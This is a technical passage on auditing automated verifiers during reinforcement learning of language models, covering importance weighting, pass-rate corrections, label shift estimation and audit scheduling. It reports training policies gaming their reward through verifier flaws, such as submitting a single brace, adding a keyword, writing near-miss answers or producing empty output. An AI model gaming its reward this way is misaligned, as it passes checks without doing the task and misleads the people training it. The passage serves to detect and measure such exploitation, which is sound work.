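Suppose a single brace makes up one in a million of π₀'s answers and half of πₜ's. The correct weight for a brace is then 500,000, but a sample of 1,000 old answers almost certainly contains no such answer. If πₜ otherwise writes as before, every answer in the sample has a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000 and the estimated FPR is exactly the same as in the first audit. Weighting could have failed in this way in Huang and colleagues' training run on mathematics, where the policy learned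 to submit a single brace.

Averaging the weights before normalising them can reveal the problem. The true average is 1, but the sample average here is 0.5 because half of what πₜ writes has no counterpart in the sample. This check becomes less reliable as the weights vary more, because the sample average becomes more uncertain.

Landesberg and Narayan check coverage differently. They compute how improbable each old answer is under the new model, per token, and count it as covered if it is no more improbable than the 90th percentile of the new model's own answers. Coverage was 80% for the copy of the original configuration and between 19% and 49% for the other three, well below the 70% that they recommend as a minimum.

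### An experiment with exact weights

The LessWrong post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tested weighting in a setting where the probabilities are exact. A half-billion-parameter model played Wordle, the word-guessing game, choosing only from a list of 156 words. The author recorded 2,000 games played by one policy, with 15% of guesses chosen at random so that every word had a reasonable chance of being guessed. The author used these games to estimate other policies' scores on a flawed reward, then had those policies play to obtain their actual scores.

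The flawed reward gave more points for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. Three of the policies exploited this flaw, scoring higher on the reward but lower on a measure of how quickly they solved games.

| New policy | Effective share | Estimated reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objective, slightly different training | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
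| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Exploiter, mild | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Exploiter that solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Exploiter that rarely solves a game | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The estimates were accurate for the two policies with an effective share above 0.05, the minimum the author had set in advance. For all three exploiters, the share rounded to zero. Two of their estimates were still close to the truth, but the third was off by 0.12, and it would have been impossible to tell from the old games which one was wrong.

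A collapse in the effective sample size is not evidence of exploitation, because the better player's effective sample size also fell below the minimum. In a comparison of one exploiter with a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance, none of six statistics based on the old games met the preset standard for detecting exploitation specifically. The share of a policy's guesses that the original policy would almost never have made looked more promising. It was at most 5% for harmless and better policies, 12% for the worse player and 15–16% for the exploiters. An exploiter that keeps to plausible guesses could evade this measure, but no such exploiter was built.

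The experiment used one random seed. Its exploiters were models trained to imitate a scripted player, because seven attempts to produce an exploiter with reinforcement learning (GRPO) failed. A policy that drifts gradually towards an exploit during reinforcement learning might pass through a stage in which weighting still works.

### Flattened and clipped weights

Statisticians often accept some bias to make the weights more even. One way is flattening, which raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. In the log-normal model, this increases the effective share of labels from exp(−σ²) to exp(−η²σ²). With a KL divergence of 4.5 nats and η = 0.5, 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 105.

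The estimate then describes a policy between π₀ and πₜ. On a single prompt, the flattened weights turn π₀ into a distribution proportional to π₀^(1−η) · πₜ^η. If πₜ follows the exponential formula, which multiplies each accepted answer's weight by exp(1/β), flattening changes this factor to exp(η/β), as if training had gone less far. In the earlier calculation, the prompt's FPR rose from 0.010 to 0.600 at 1/β = 5. For that prompt, an estimate with η = 0.4 would approach 0.069, which was the FPR at 1/β = 2.

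Clipping lowers every weight above a set limit to that limit. In the keyword example, a limit of 5 raises the effective sample size from 97 to 342 but lowers the estimated FPR from 0.50 to 0.24. Both methods pull the estimate towards the old rate. They are therefore most misleading if the policy has learned to trigger an error, because they reduce the weights of the answers that show the error.

Landesberg and Narayan used a more elaborate method that replaces the raw weights with a smooth function of the judge's score. For the three changed configurations, this raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the actual sample to between 82% and 95%. Yet across all five configurations, the resulting estimates ranked pairs of configurations correctly by quality only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. A high effective sample size after smoothing shows only that the weights are even,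 and the sample may still lack the answers that matter.

### Reweighting the labels of a reward model

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used importance weights to retrain a reward model during a run. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and its score serves as the reward.

A reward model usually can't represent people's preferences exactly, so it has to compromise. The compromise that fits π₀'s answers best is generally not the one that fits πₜ's answers best. Ordinary training on π₀'s answers therefore gives a statistically inconsistent estimate of the reward model needed at step t, because collecting more labels only brings the reward model closer to the compromise that fits π₀'s answers.

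Weighting corrects this in principle. Each labelled pair's weight is the product of its two answers' importance weights, so the weighted average loss over old pairs equals the loss on pairs from πₜ. Minimizing this loss gives the right compromise as the number of labels grows. However, the paper's bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest possible weight, which can be enormous for whole answers.

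The practical method works in stages. After the policy has trained on 100,000 samples, the team reweights the old pairs and retrains the reward model on them. They also change the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of π₀, and they reset the optimizer and the value function, which predicts rewards. The policy then trains for another stage.

The experiments used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chat requests. A larger reward model, rather than people, labeled the pairs and judged the final answers. The table shows how often this model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The first row is an average over three seeds, and every other row comes from a single seed.

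| Policy and task | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and smaller for chat, but the weights probably did not cause them. The team flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001 to keep the variance manageable. If πₜ is e⁸⁰ times as likely as π₀ to write a pair, the flattened weight is exp(0.08), or about 1.08. The main experiments also capped each ratio at 10 before flattening, so no weight could exceed 1.0023. Weights this close to equal can hardly make the old pairs resemble πₜ's answers.

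When the team added parts of the method separately, the results suggested a different cause. This ablation used Pythia 1B on summaries, with one seed.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard (PPO) | 59.6% |
| With resets of the optimizer and value function | 60.0% |
| With the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone gives 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the full method. The remaining 4.2 points might come from the importance weights, from retraining the reward model regardless of weights, or from chance. Win rates in the main experiment had a standard deviation of about two to three points between seeds, so a 4.2-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence. The ablation did not include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect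 of the importance weights.

The team also tried exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 with no cap, and the win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% without a clear trend. At 0.03, a log-ratio of 80 gives a weight of 11, so some of these runs had clearly unequal weights. They did no better than the runs with nearly equal weights.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues later tested changing the KL reference repeatedly without reweighting, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Using GRPO, they raised Pythia 1B's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, higher than the full method had reached with PPO. Three of the four models improved, and the fourth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, stayed at about 82%.

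They also measured the accuracy of the unchanged reward model on the policy's current answers. After each change of the KL reference, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off, and the reward model's error fell as training continued. They suggest that the policy had moved to a region where small changes in the answers no longer cause large changes in reward. Together, the two papers give good evidence for changing the KL reference, but little evidence that heavily flattened weights can correct for a change in policy.

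### Ratios from a classifier

A team can also estimate the weights without any token probabilities. They sample unlabelled answers from πₜ, mix them with the old ones, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier gives an old answer a probability h of being new, its estimated weight is

w ≈ [h / (1 − h)] · (number of old answers / number of new answers)

The classifier usually receives an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text. If it estimates the ratio correctly, each weight is the average of the exact weights of all answers with the same embedding. Averaging removes the variation caused by harmless differences in phrasing, so these weights vary less than the exact ones. But the error-rate estimate then depends on the stronger assumption that answers with the same embedding are equally likely to be wrong, and to be wrongly accepted, under both policies.

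In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tested such weights on recordings of everyday places. They labelled part of a collection of 1,620 recordings and tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the whole collection. When they labelled recordings that were as different from each other as possible, the accuracy estimate was too low, and weighting brought it close to the true value. Weighting overshot the true value when they labelled typical examples from clusters, and changed nothing when they labelled the recordings the classifier was least sure about. All the recordings came from one collection, so missing types of input were less of a problem than they would be for a new policy.

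Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models that judge answers by stating the probability that each is correct. A simple formula fitted to labelled examples corrects these probabilities. They tested whether a formula fitted in one domain, such as mathematics, works in another, such as summarizing, using 13 judges and eight domains.

They first prove that exact weighting recovers the error in the new domain if covariate shift holds. If estimated weights fail, there are thus four possible reasons:

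- the relationship between inputs and correct labels has changed;
- the old data contain nothing like some of the new data;
- the estimated ratios are wrong;
- the sample is too small, or steps such as clipping have distorted the result.

An audit largely avoids the first and third problems if it has exact probabilities for full answers and the verifier and reference stay fixed. Missing answers and small samples are still problems. If the audit uses a classifier on embeddings instead, all four problems are possible.

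Afrin and Shihab built artificial cases to separate these reasons. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities, so lower is better.

| Case | No weights | Estimated weights | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs shift strongly | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Inputs shift mildly | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Correct labels change | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
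| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

The first row shows that their weighting works when its assumptions hold. On the real domains it had no effect because the old and new data did not overlap. The classifier, which used the words of the questions, typically separated the two domains perfectly, so all the old examples looked equally unlike the new ones and got nearly equal weights after clipping and normalising. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which is almost perfect, even though the old data had nothing in common with the new.

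Two checkpoints of one policy are much more alike than mathematics and summarizing are, so overlap should be better in an audit. The classifier would need different features, though, because both checkpoints answer the same prompts, and a classifier given only the prompts could not detect any change.

Labelling a few new examples worked better than reweighting old labels. With 16 labels from the new domain, a simple correction reduced the Brier score by 0.171 on average and made it worse in 9% of cases. The weighted correction reduced it by 0.052 and made it worse in 34%.

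### Adding predicted labels

Old labels can also train a model to predict the reference verdict. Let q be the predicted probability that an answer is wrong. A doubly robust estimator applies these predictions to new, unlabelled answers from πₜ and uses the weighted old labels to correct them. The share of πₜ's answers that are wrong and accepted is approximately

average of V·q over new answers + average of w·V·(1 − c − q) over old answers

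The same calculation without V gives the share of answers that are wrong, and dividing the first result by this share gives the FPR. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the weights or the predictions are right. Good predictions also keep the differences 1 − c − q small, so uneven weights add less error to the estimate.

However, both parts can fail together if πₜ produces a new kind of answer. The predictions for such answers have no basis, and the old sample contains no answers of that kind to correct the errors.

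Landesberg and Narayan expected this combination to perform best in their comparison of model configurations. It ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, but they got 94.4% without importance weights by scoring new answers with the cheap judge and adjusting its scores to match GPT-5's. The weighted correction added noise and almost no information.

Instead of reusing old answers for the correction, a team can label a small random sample of πₜ's own answers and use these in the second term. Every weight is then 1. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 new labels per policy to check whether an old adjustment still works. Exact weights are more useful when policies are close, for instance to pool labels from neighbouring checkpoints a fraction of a nat apart.

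## Inferring correctness from the pass rate

At every step, a training run records the pass rate, which is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. If the verifier's TPR and FPR have not changed since the last audit, a team can calculate the share of correct answers from the pass rate, without new labels or importance weights.

### The formula and its uncertainty

Let a be the pass rate. The accepted answers are the correct ones that the verifier accepts plus the wrong ones that it accepts, so

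a = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p

Solving for p gives

p = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose an audit of π₀ found a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and the pass rate has since risen to 0.82. Then p = (0.82 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.90. Answers that are both correct and accepted make up 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 of all answers, so precision is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers.

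Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the estimate's approximate variance. With n new unlabelled answers, and an old audit that labelled m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, it is

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

With 10,000 new answers and 200 old labels each for correct and wrong answers, the standard error in the example is 2.4 percentage points, almost all of it from uncertainty about recall. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels would assign about 328 of the 400 to correct answers, which lowers the standard error to 2.0 points. But this leaves only 72 wrong answers for measuring the FPR, which makes it a poor choice for an audit meant to catch a rising FPR.

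The team could instead label 400 of πₜ's own answers and count the correct ones. This estimate would have a standard error of 1.5 points and require no assumptions about the verifier. For a verifier with these rates, Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that the formula beats direct labelling only if p is between about 0.17 and 0.83. They also tested seven judging models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and direct labelling had the lower variance for all seven. The formula saves labels mainly when a team reuses one audit for many checkpoints.

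### More than two categories

Black Box Shift Estimation, the method that Lipton and colleagues introduced, extends the formula to any number of labels. Let q list the current share of each true label and b the current share of each verdict. The confusion matrix C, measured in the old audit, holds the probability of each verdict (row) given each true label (column). Then

b = C · q, and therefore q = C⁻¹ · b

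For a verifier that accepts or rejects, the first row of b = C · q is the pass-rate equation. C has an inverse as long as TPR and FPR differ.

Like TPR and FPR, C stays the same under label shift, because the verdict depends on the true label only through the answer. The old sample must also contain every label that now occurs. Lipton and colleagues' error bound has separate terms for the labelled and unlabelled samples, so even unlimited unlabelled answers can't make up for a small labelled sample.

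Extra categories make the estimate noisier. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that graded 1,000 items on a six-point scale and favoured the middle grades. It gave "weak accept" to 312 items on average, although the true number was 250. Correcting this count with a matrix estimated from 200 labels brought the average to 265 but raised its standard error from 2.4 to 11.8.

### Using scores instead of verdicts

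Some verifiers also produce a score s, such as the probability that an answer is correct, and an accept-or-reject verdict discards most of this information. The maximum-likelihood method uses the scores directly. If p₀ was the share correct in the audit, it chooses the p that maximizes the average, over the new answers, of

log[s · p/p₀ + (1 − s) · (1 − p)/(1 − p₀)]

A simple iterative procedure finds this p. It starts with a guess, uses the guess to revise each answer's probability of being correct, and takes the average of the revised probabilities as its next guess. Suppose half of the old answers were correct and the current guess is 80%. An answer with a score of 0.7 then has a weight of 0.7 × (0.8/0.5) = 1.12 for being correct and 0.3 × (0.2/0.5) = 0.12 for being incorrect, so its revised probability of being correct is 1.12/(1.12 + 0.12) ≈ 0.90.

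The scores have to be calibrated on the old answers, so that, for example, 70% of the old answers with a score of 0.7 were correct. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that calibration and a condition like the invertibility of C are enough for the estimate to converge to the truth under label shift. In their experiments on synthetic data and images, the estimate's mean squared error was two to ten times lower than that of Black Box Shift Estimation. They attribute the difference to the information that a confusion matrix discards. With only accept-or-reject verdicts, maximum likelihood gives the same p as the pass-rate formula, except that it returns 0 or 1 when the formula gives a value outside that range.

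### Following the share correct through a run

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, apply Black Box Shift Estimation to a stream of data. They measure the confusion matrix once, on labelled data, and use it to estimate the label shares in each small unlabelled batch. They use these estimates to update a classifier. Single batches are so noisy that an estimated share can be negative. Their algorithm combines several learners that adapt at different speeds, so it works without advance knowledge of how fast the label shares will change.

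Someone monitoring a verifier needs only the estimates of p. With 256 answers per step and the rates in the example, p can be estimated from one step's pass rate with a standard error of 3.0 points, assuming the answers are independent and the old rates are exact. Averaging the last 20 steps reduces the standard error to 0.7 points, but if p is rising by 0.2 points per step, the average lags behind the current value by 1.9 points. Lipton and colleagues point out the same trade-off between noise and freshness.

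All of these methods assume that the verifier's pass rates on correct and on incorrect answers stay fixed. If the FPR has changed since the audit, the estimate is biased, and averaging over a longer stream reduces only its sampling error.

### The same pass rate from a worse verifier

The pass rate of 0.82 in the example has other possible explanations.

| TPR | FPR | Share correct | Pass rate | Precision |
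|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

A team that relies on the old audit would report the first row in all four cases. It can't distinguish the rows using unlabelled verdicts, because these give only one equation for three unknowns. Even if the team knew that recall was still 0.9, the share of correct answers could be anywhere from 0 to 0.91.

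Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that nobody can determine a classifier's accuracy on new data without assuming something about how the data changed, even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data. In one of their examples, the same data imply different error rates under covariate shift and label shift. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) also treats an assumption about the shift as necessary.

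The label shift assumption is unlikely to hold during reinforcement learning, because training mainly removes the wrong answers that the verifier rejects. The earlier single-prompt calculation, which started with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.01, shows how inaccurate this can make the formula's estimate.

| 1/β | Pass rate | True share correct | Formula with the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
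| 1 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.21 |

At 1/β = 2, the formula overestimates the share correct by 16 points, while the uncorrected pass rate happens to be almost exactly right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of such errors. In the terms used here,

error in p = [p · (change in TPR) + (1 − p) · (change in FPR)] / (old TPR − old FPR)

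Training tends to raise both TPR and FPR, so the errors from the two changes add up. At 1/β = 2, about 12 of the 16 points of error come from the higher TPR and only 3 from the higher FPR, which is still 0.07. Because the estimate divides by the old TPR − FPR, the same drift causes a larger error if the verifier was weak to begin with.

### Corrections for judging models

Lee and colleagues recommend the pass-rate formula for evaluating models with an LLM judge because it stays unbiased when true accuracy changes. They compared it with four other estimators in a simulation where the judge had a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Half of the new answers were correct, while the share correct among the old labelled answers varied from 25% to 75%. Only the pass-rate formula was unbiased across that whole range.

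The third column of the table gives the average result that each estimator would produce at the 25% end of that range. The last column covers a case they did not simulate, in which half the answers are correct in both samples but the FPR has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. The correct result is 0.50 in both columns.

| Estimator | What has to stay fixed | Accuracy has changed | FPR has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
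| Uncorrected pass rate | (uses no labels) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Share correct among the labelled answers | Share correct | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pass rate plus the average of label minus verdict | That average | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Share correct given each verdict, applied to the new verdicts | Share correct among accepted and among rejected answers | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Pass-rate formula | TPR and FPR | 0.50 | 0.75 |

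The formula is the best of the five if only accuracy has changed and ties for the worst if only the false positive rate has, but a training run usually changes both.

Lee and colleagues explicitly require that the probability of each verdict given the true label be the same for the old and new answers. They justify this condition by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both. The answers can still differ, however, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break the condition.

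Their experiments don't test how well the correction works when the judge's error rates change. The simulation held those rates fixed. On Chatbot Arena, they measured the rates on a random tenth of the human-labelled pairs and tested the correction on the rest, so both sets were drawn from the same mix of pairs. The correction worked well there, and their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

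Fiedler tested the condition by measuring judges' rates on one model's answers and applying them to another's. The judges read the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions and decided whether it led to the correct answer. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a TPR of 0.99 for Qwen's answers but 0.75 for Gemma's. Its FPR was about 0.6 for both.

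Gemma's true accuracy was 77%, and the judge accepted 70% of its answers. With the judge's rates measured on Qwen, the formula estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%. The error equation accounts for about 46 points of this 52-point underestimate. The underestimate made Gemma look 33 points worse than Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49) when it was actually 5 points better. On mathematics questions, the judge's rates differed much less between the models, but the formula still made Gemma look 9 points worse when the two were almost equally accurate.

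A refined version of the third estimator in the table, using the same number of labels but on both models' own answers, at least got the direction right in biology, putting Gemma 15 points ahead. Fiedler also shows that this estimator gains nothing from borrowed labels, because adjusting it to be unbiased for a different model turns it into the pass-rate formula.

Gemma and Qwen differ more than two neighbouring checkpoints do, so these errors are probably larger than a short stretch of training would cause. Still, they show that a judge's error rates can change even when the judge and its prompt stay the same.

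### What an impossible value reveals

If the old rates still hold, the pass rate must lie between the FPR and the TPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a pass rate of 0.95 implies that the fraction of correct answers is p = 1.06, which is impossible. Either the old rates are wrong or the excess is sampling error. If the team measured the TPR on 200 correct answers and the pass rate on 1,000 new answers, the excess of 5 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the rates have changed. If they measured the TPR on only 50 correct answers, the excess is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

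The pass rate is a weighted average of the current TPR and FPR, so at least one of them must now be 0.95 or higher. The policy may have learned to write its correct answers in a form that the verifier recognizes, or the verifier may be accepting nearly everything, and distinguishing between the two requires new labels.

Many implementations hide this warning. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, and maximum likelihood estimates always stay within the allowed range. A team that wants to use the check should keep the raw value.

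A plausible value, however, proves nothing. If p stays at 0.8 and recall at 0.9, the formula's estimate doesn't exceed 1 until the FPR passes 0.9.

Comparing the answers themselves is a more sensitive check. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old labelled answers to match the estimated label shares, then comparing their features with those of the new answers. The verifier described earlier accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and all wrong answers that contain a keyword. If 8% of wrong answers contained the keyword at the audit, the FPR was about 0.1. At p = 0.90, the keyword should then appear in 0.8% of all answers, assuming correct answers never contain it. If the second row of the table of explanations is true instead, the keyword appears in 9.8% of answers, and a simple count reveals the problem.

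This check can miss changes in features that nobody compared. It can also raise a false alarm, because label shift is a stronger condition than the formula requires. If answers become longer and the verifier's error rates are the same for long and short answers, label shift no longer holds but the formula still works.

### Where the formula remains useful

The formula is safe to use if the errors are random, because the policy then can't affect TPR or FPR. Errors from a test server that occasionally times out, regardless of which program it is running, are close to random.

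Inferring correctness from the pass rate also works better when the verifier almost never accepts wrong answers. With an FPR of zero, the formula reduces to p = a/TPR, and only the TPR can drift. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule checker that produced no false positives but 10.4% false negatives on a set of competition mathematics problems. They also describe a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct result is 10,000 or more, so even a rule checker's FPR needs an audit on the kind of problem used in training.

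If neither rate has moved by more than δ since the last audit, the estimate of p is off by at most δ/(TPR − FPR), apart from sampling error. With the rates in the example, a drift of 2 points causes an error of at most 2.5 points. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, the same drift could cause an error of up to 10 points. How long δ stays small depends on the verifier's flaw. With the near-miss flaw that Egashira and colleagues planted, it stayed small for fewer than 50 steps.

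If a team already knows how a verifier fails, it can estimate the error rates for each type of answer. For example, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for short and long answers, applying the correction within each group and combining the results. For the keyword flaw, a team using Black Box Shift Estimation can use three labels: correct answers, wrong answers with the keyword and other wrong answers. An accept or reject verdict can't distinguish three labels, so the team also records whether each accepted answer contains the keyword.

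| Observed result | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Wrong with keyword | Share now observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, with keyword | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.098 |
| Accepted, without keyword | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.722 |
| Rejected | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.180 |

The first row shows that 9.8% of answers are wrong and contain the keyword. The other two rows give 0.80 as the share of answers that are correct, which is the true value, while the simple formula gave 0.90. The overall FPR has risen fivefold, but the new estimate depends only on the rate for each type of wrong answer, and those rates have stayed the same.

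This still assumes that answers with the keyword are always wrong. In the "Certainly" runs of Egashira and colleagues, most such answers were correct, and a matrix like this one would have counted them as wrong. Because the verifier accepts every answer with the keyword, right or wrong, the team can't use its verdicts to correct this mistake and would have to label a few of those answers.

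## When to audit again

Error rates from an old audit become unreliable once the policy starts writing new kinds of answers, so a team has to decide when to collect new labels. It can audit at fixed intervals, audit when an easily measured signal changes, or label a few answers at every step. The best choice depends largely on how fast an error can spread.

### How fast an error can spread

Suppose a policy has just begun to exploit a flaw in the verifier. The exploiting answers make up 0.1% of accepted answers, and their odds double every 20 steps. After t steps,

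odds = (0.001/0.999) · 2^(t/20)

and their share of accepted answers is odds/(1 + odds). The table compares two ways of spending 100 labels per 100 steps. One is an audit of 100 accepted answers at a single step, and the other is labelling one accepted answer at every step. The last two columns give the chance that at least one labelled answer exploits the flaw.

| Step | Share of accepted answers | 100 labels at this step | One label per step so far |
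|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 0% |
| 60 | 0.8% | 55% | 19% |
| 80 | 1.6% | 80% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 96% | 59% |
| 120 | 6.0% | over 99% | 84% |
| 140 | 11% | over 99% | 97% |
| 200 | 51% | over 99% | over 99% |

An audit at about step 100 or later will probably detect the behaviour, and by about step 200 half of all accepted answers exploit the flaw. If one audit comes just before step 100 and misses the behaviour, the next has to come before step 200, so audits must be less than 100 steps apart. If training continues for 30 steps while people label the answers, the limit drops to about 70.

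An audit with 300 labels instead of 100 would detect the behaviour only about 32 steps earlier, because the behaviour's share grows exponentially.

The calculation also assumes that the labeller recognizes a single exploiting answer as something new. If 5% of accepted answers were already wrong for ordinary reasons, one more wrong answer would not stand out. A team that only counts errors might raise an alarm at ten or more wrong answers in 100, which happens by chance about 3% of the time. This alarm would become likely only when exploiting answers reached about 8% of accepted answers, around step 130, which leaves 70 steps until they make up half. Recording the kind of mistake in each wrong answer would reveal the exploit about 30 steps earlier, without labelling more answers.

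Labelling one answer per step has a 95% chance of finding the behaviour by step 135, when its share is about 10%. An audit can find it sooner or let it grow much further, depending on when the audit is done. Labelling one answer per step gives a poor estimate of the current error rate, though, because the last 100 labels come from 100 different versions of the policy. If the rate is rising, their average lags behind it.

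### Published onset times

In the training runs described earlier, exploitation became visible from about step 50 to about step 450 or slightly later. Gupta and Joshi cite further cases within this range. In one, the policy began to exploit a fixed confidence score near step 100. In another, the training reward diverged from the true reward at about step 250, even though the verifier was a deterministic logic checker.

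Repeating a run with a different random seed can change the result. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a team trained a policy against the same judge with ten random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers, a behavior that became permanent within about 170 steps. So the onset time in one run is a weak guide to the onset time in another.

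A careful audit could also find the behaviour before the published times, because Wang and colleagues required the planted feature to appear in at least 15% to 30% of high-scoring answers, depending on the threshold. In the doubling example, the exploiting answers reach 15% at about step 150.

When choosing an audit interval, how fast a flaw's effect grows matters more than when it starts. The format bias that Wang and colleagues planted took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, regardless of the bonus size. At that speed the odds double about every 180 steps, nine times slower than in the example, so audits could be about 900 steps apart. In the arithmetic experiments with the near-miss flaw, the FPR was close to 1 by step 50, so the first audit on a 100-step schedule would have come too late.

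No single audit interval suits all these runs, and a team doesn't know in advance how fast exploitation will grow. It isn't safe to space audits further apart because early ones found little exploitation, since exploitation that starts late can also grow quickly. In the health task, the self-praise bias appeared only at step 460 and then spread fast.

### What an audit costs

With 100 labels every 100 steps, a 500-step run needs 600 labels, including those for the untrained policy. This is enough to find a new behaviour but not to measure an error rate precisely. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on multiple-choice questions, about 80% of which the model answered correctly. With 200 labels, the best practical sampling method had a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. An FPR is measured only on wrong answers,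 and there would be about 40 of those among the 200, so an estimated FPR of 10% would have a standard error of about 4.7 points.

Even under ideal conditions, correcting a judge's pass rate instead would have reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions, and for none on questions with images.

Frequent audits are affordable mainly when models supply the reference verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues needed about 23,000 panel verdicts every 25 steps, because each of their 300 prompts had about 26 criteria. Yang and colleagues used a reference judge every 20 steps. It cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for rewarding every answer.

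### Cheap signals that can trigger an audit

A team can compute some signals at almost every training step and audit the verifier when one crosses a threshold. This saves labels while little is changing, provided the signals respond to the errors that matter.

A small **KL divergence since the last audit** limits how much the policy's answers can have changed. If the divergence is D nats, the share of answers with any given property has changed by at most √(D/2). At 0.02 nats, for example, the share of wrong but accepted answers has changed by at most 10 percentage points.

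The FPR can move much further, because it is measured only on wrong answers. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong both before and after a change in the policy, but the wrong answers that the verifier accepts rise from 1% to 6% of all answers. The FPR rises from 10% to 60%, yet the KL divergence between the two policies may be only 0.075 nats. For answers of 500 tokens, that is 0.00015 nats per token, which is easy to overlook on a chart. A threshold low enough to catch this change would also raise an alarm during almost any successful training run. KL divergence is more useful for postponing an audit when the policy has hardly moved than for detecting errors.

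**Pass rate and answer length** take no extra work to track, but ordinary learning changes them too. In the example just given, the pass rate rises by only 5 points, which looks like normal progress. If accepted wrong answers replace accepted correct ones, it doesn't rise at all. An estimated share of correct answers above 100% is a clearer warning, but it is rare.

A sudden change in answer length would have revealed the mathematics run in which the policy submitted a single brace, but it would not reveal a policy that adds one word to each answer. Length is also prone to false alarms. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers became much longer under both judges, but the exploitation rate rose only under the weak one. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on the entropy of the policy's output, another common signal, as a sign of healthy training.

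**Disagreement with a stronger verifier** measures errors more directly, and it is practical to test a small sample at each check. The sample has to include accepted answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a rule checker's rejections to a small judging model. This gives a running estimate of the false-negative rate, but it can't detect false positives because the judging model never checks an accepted answer.

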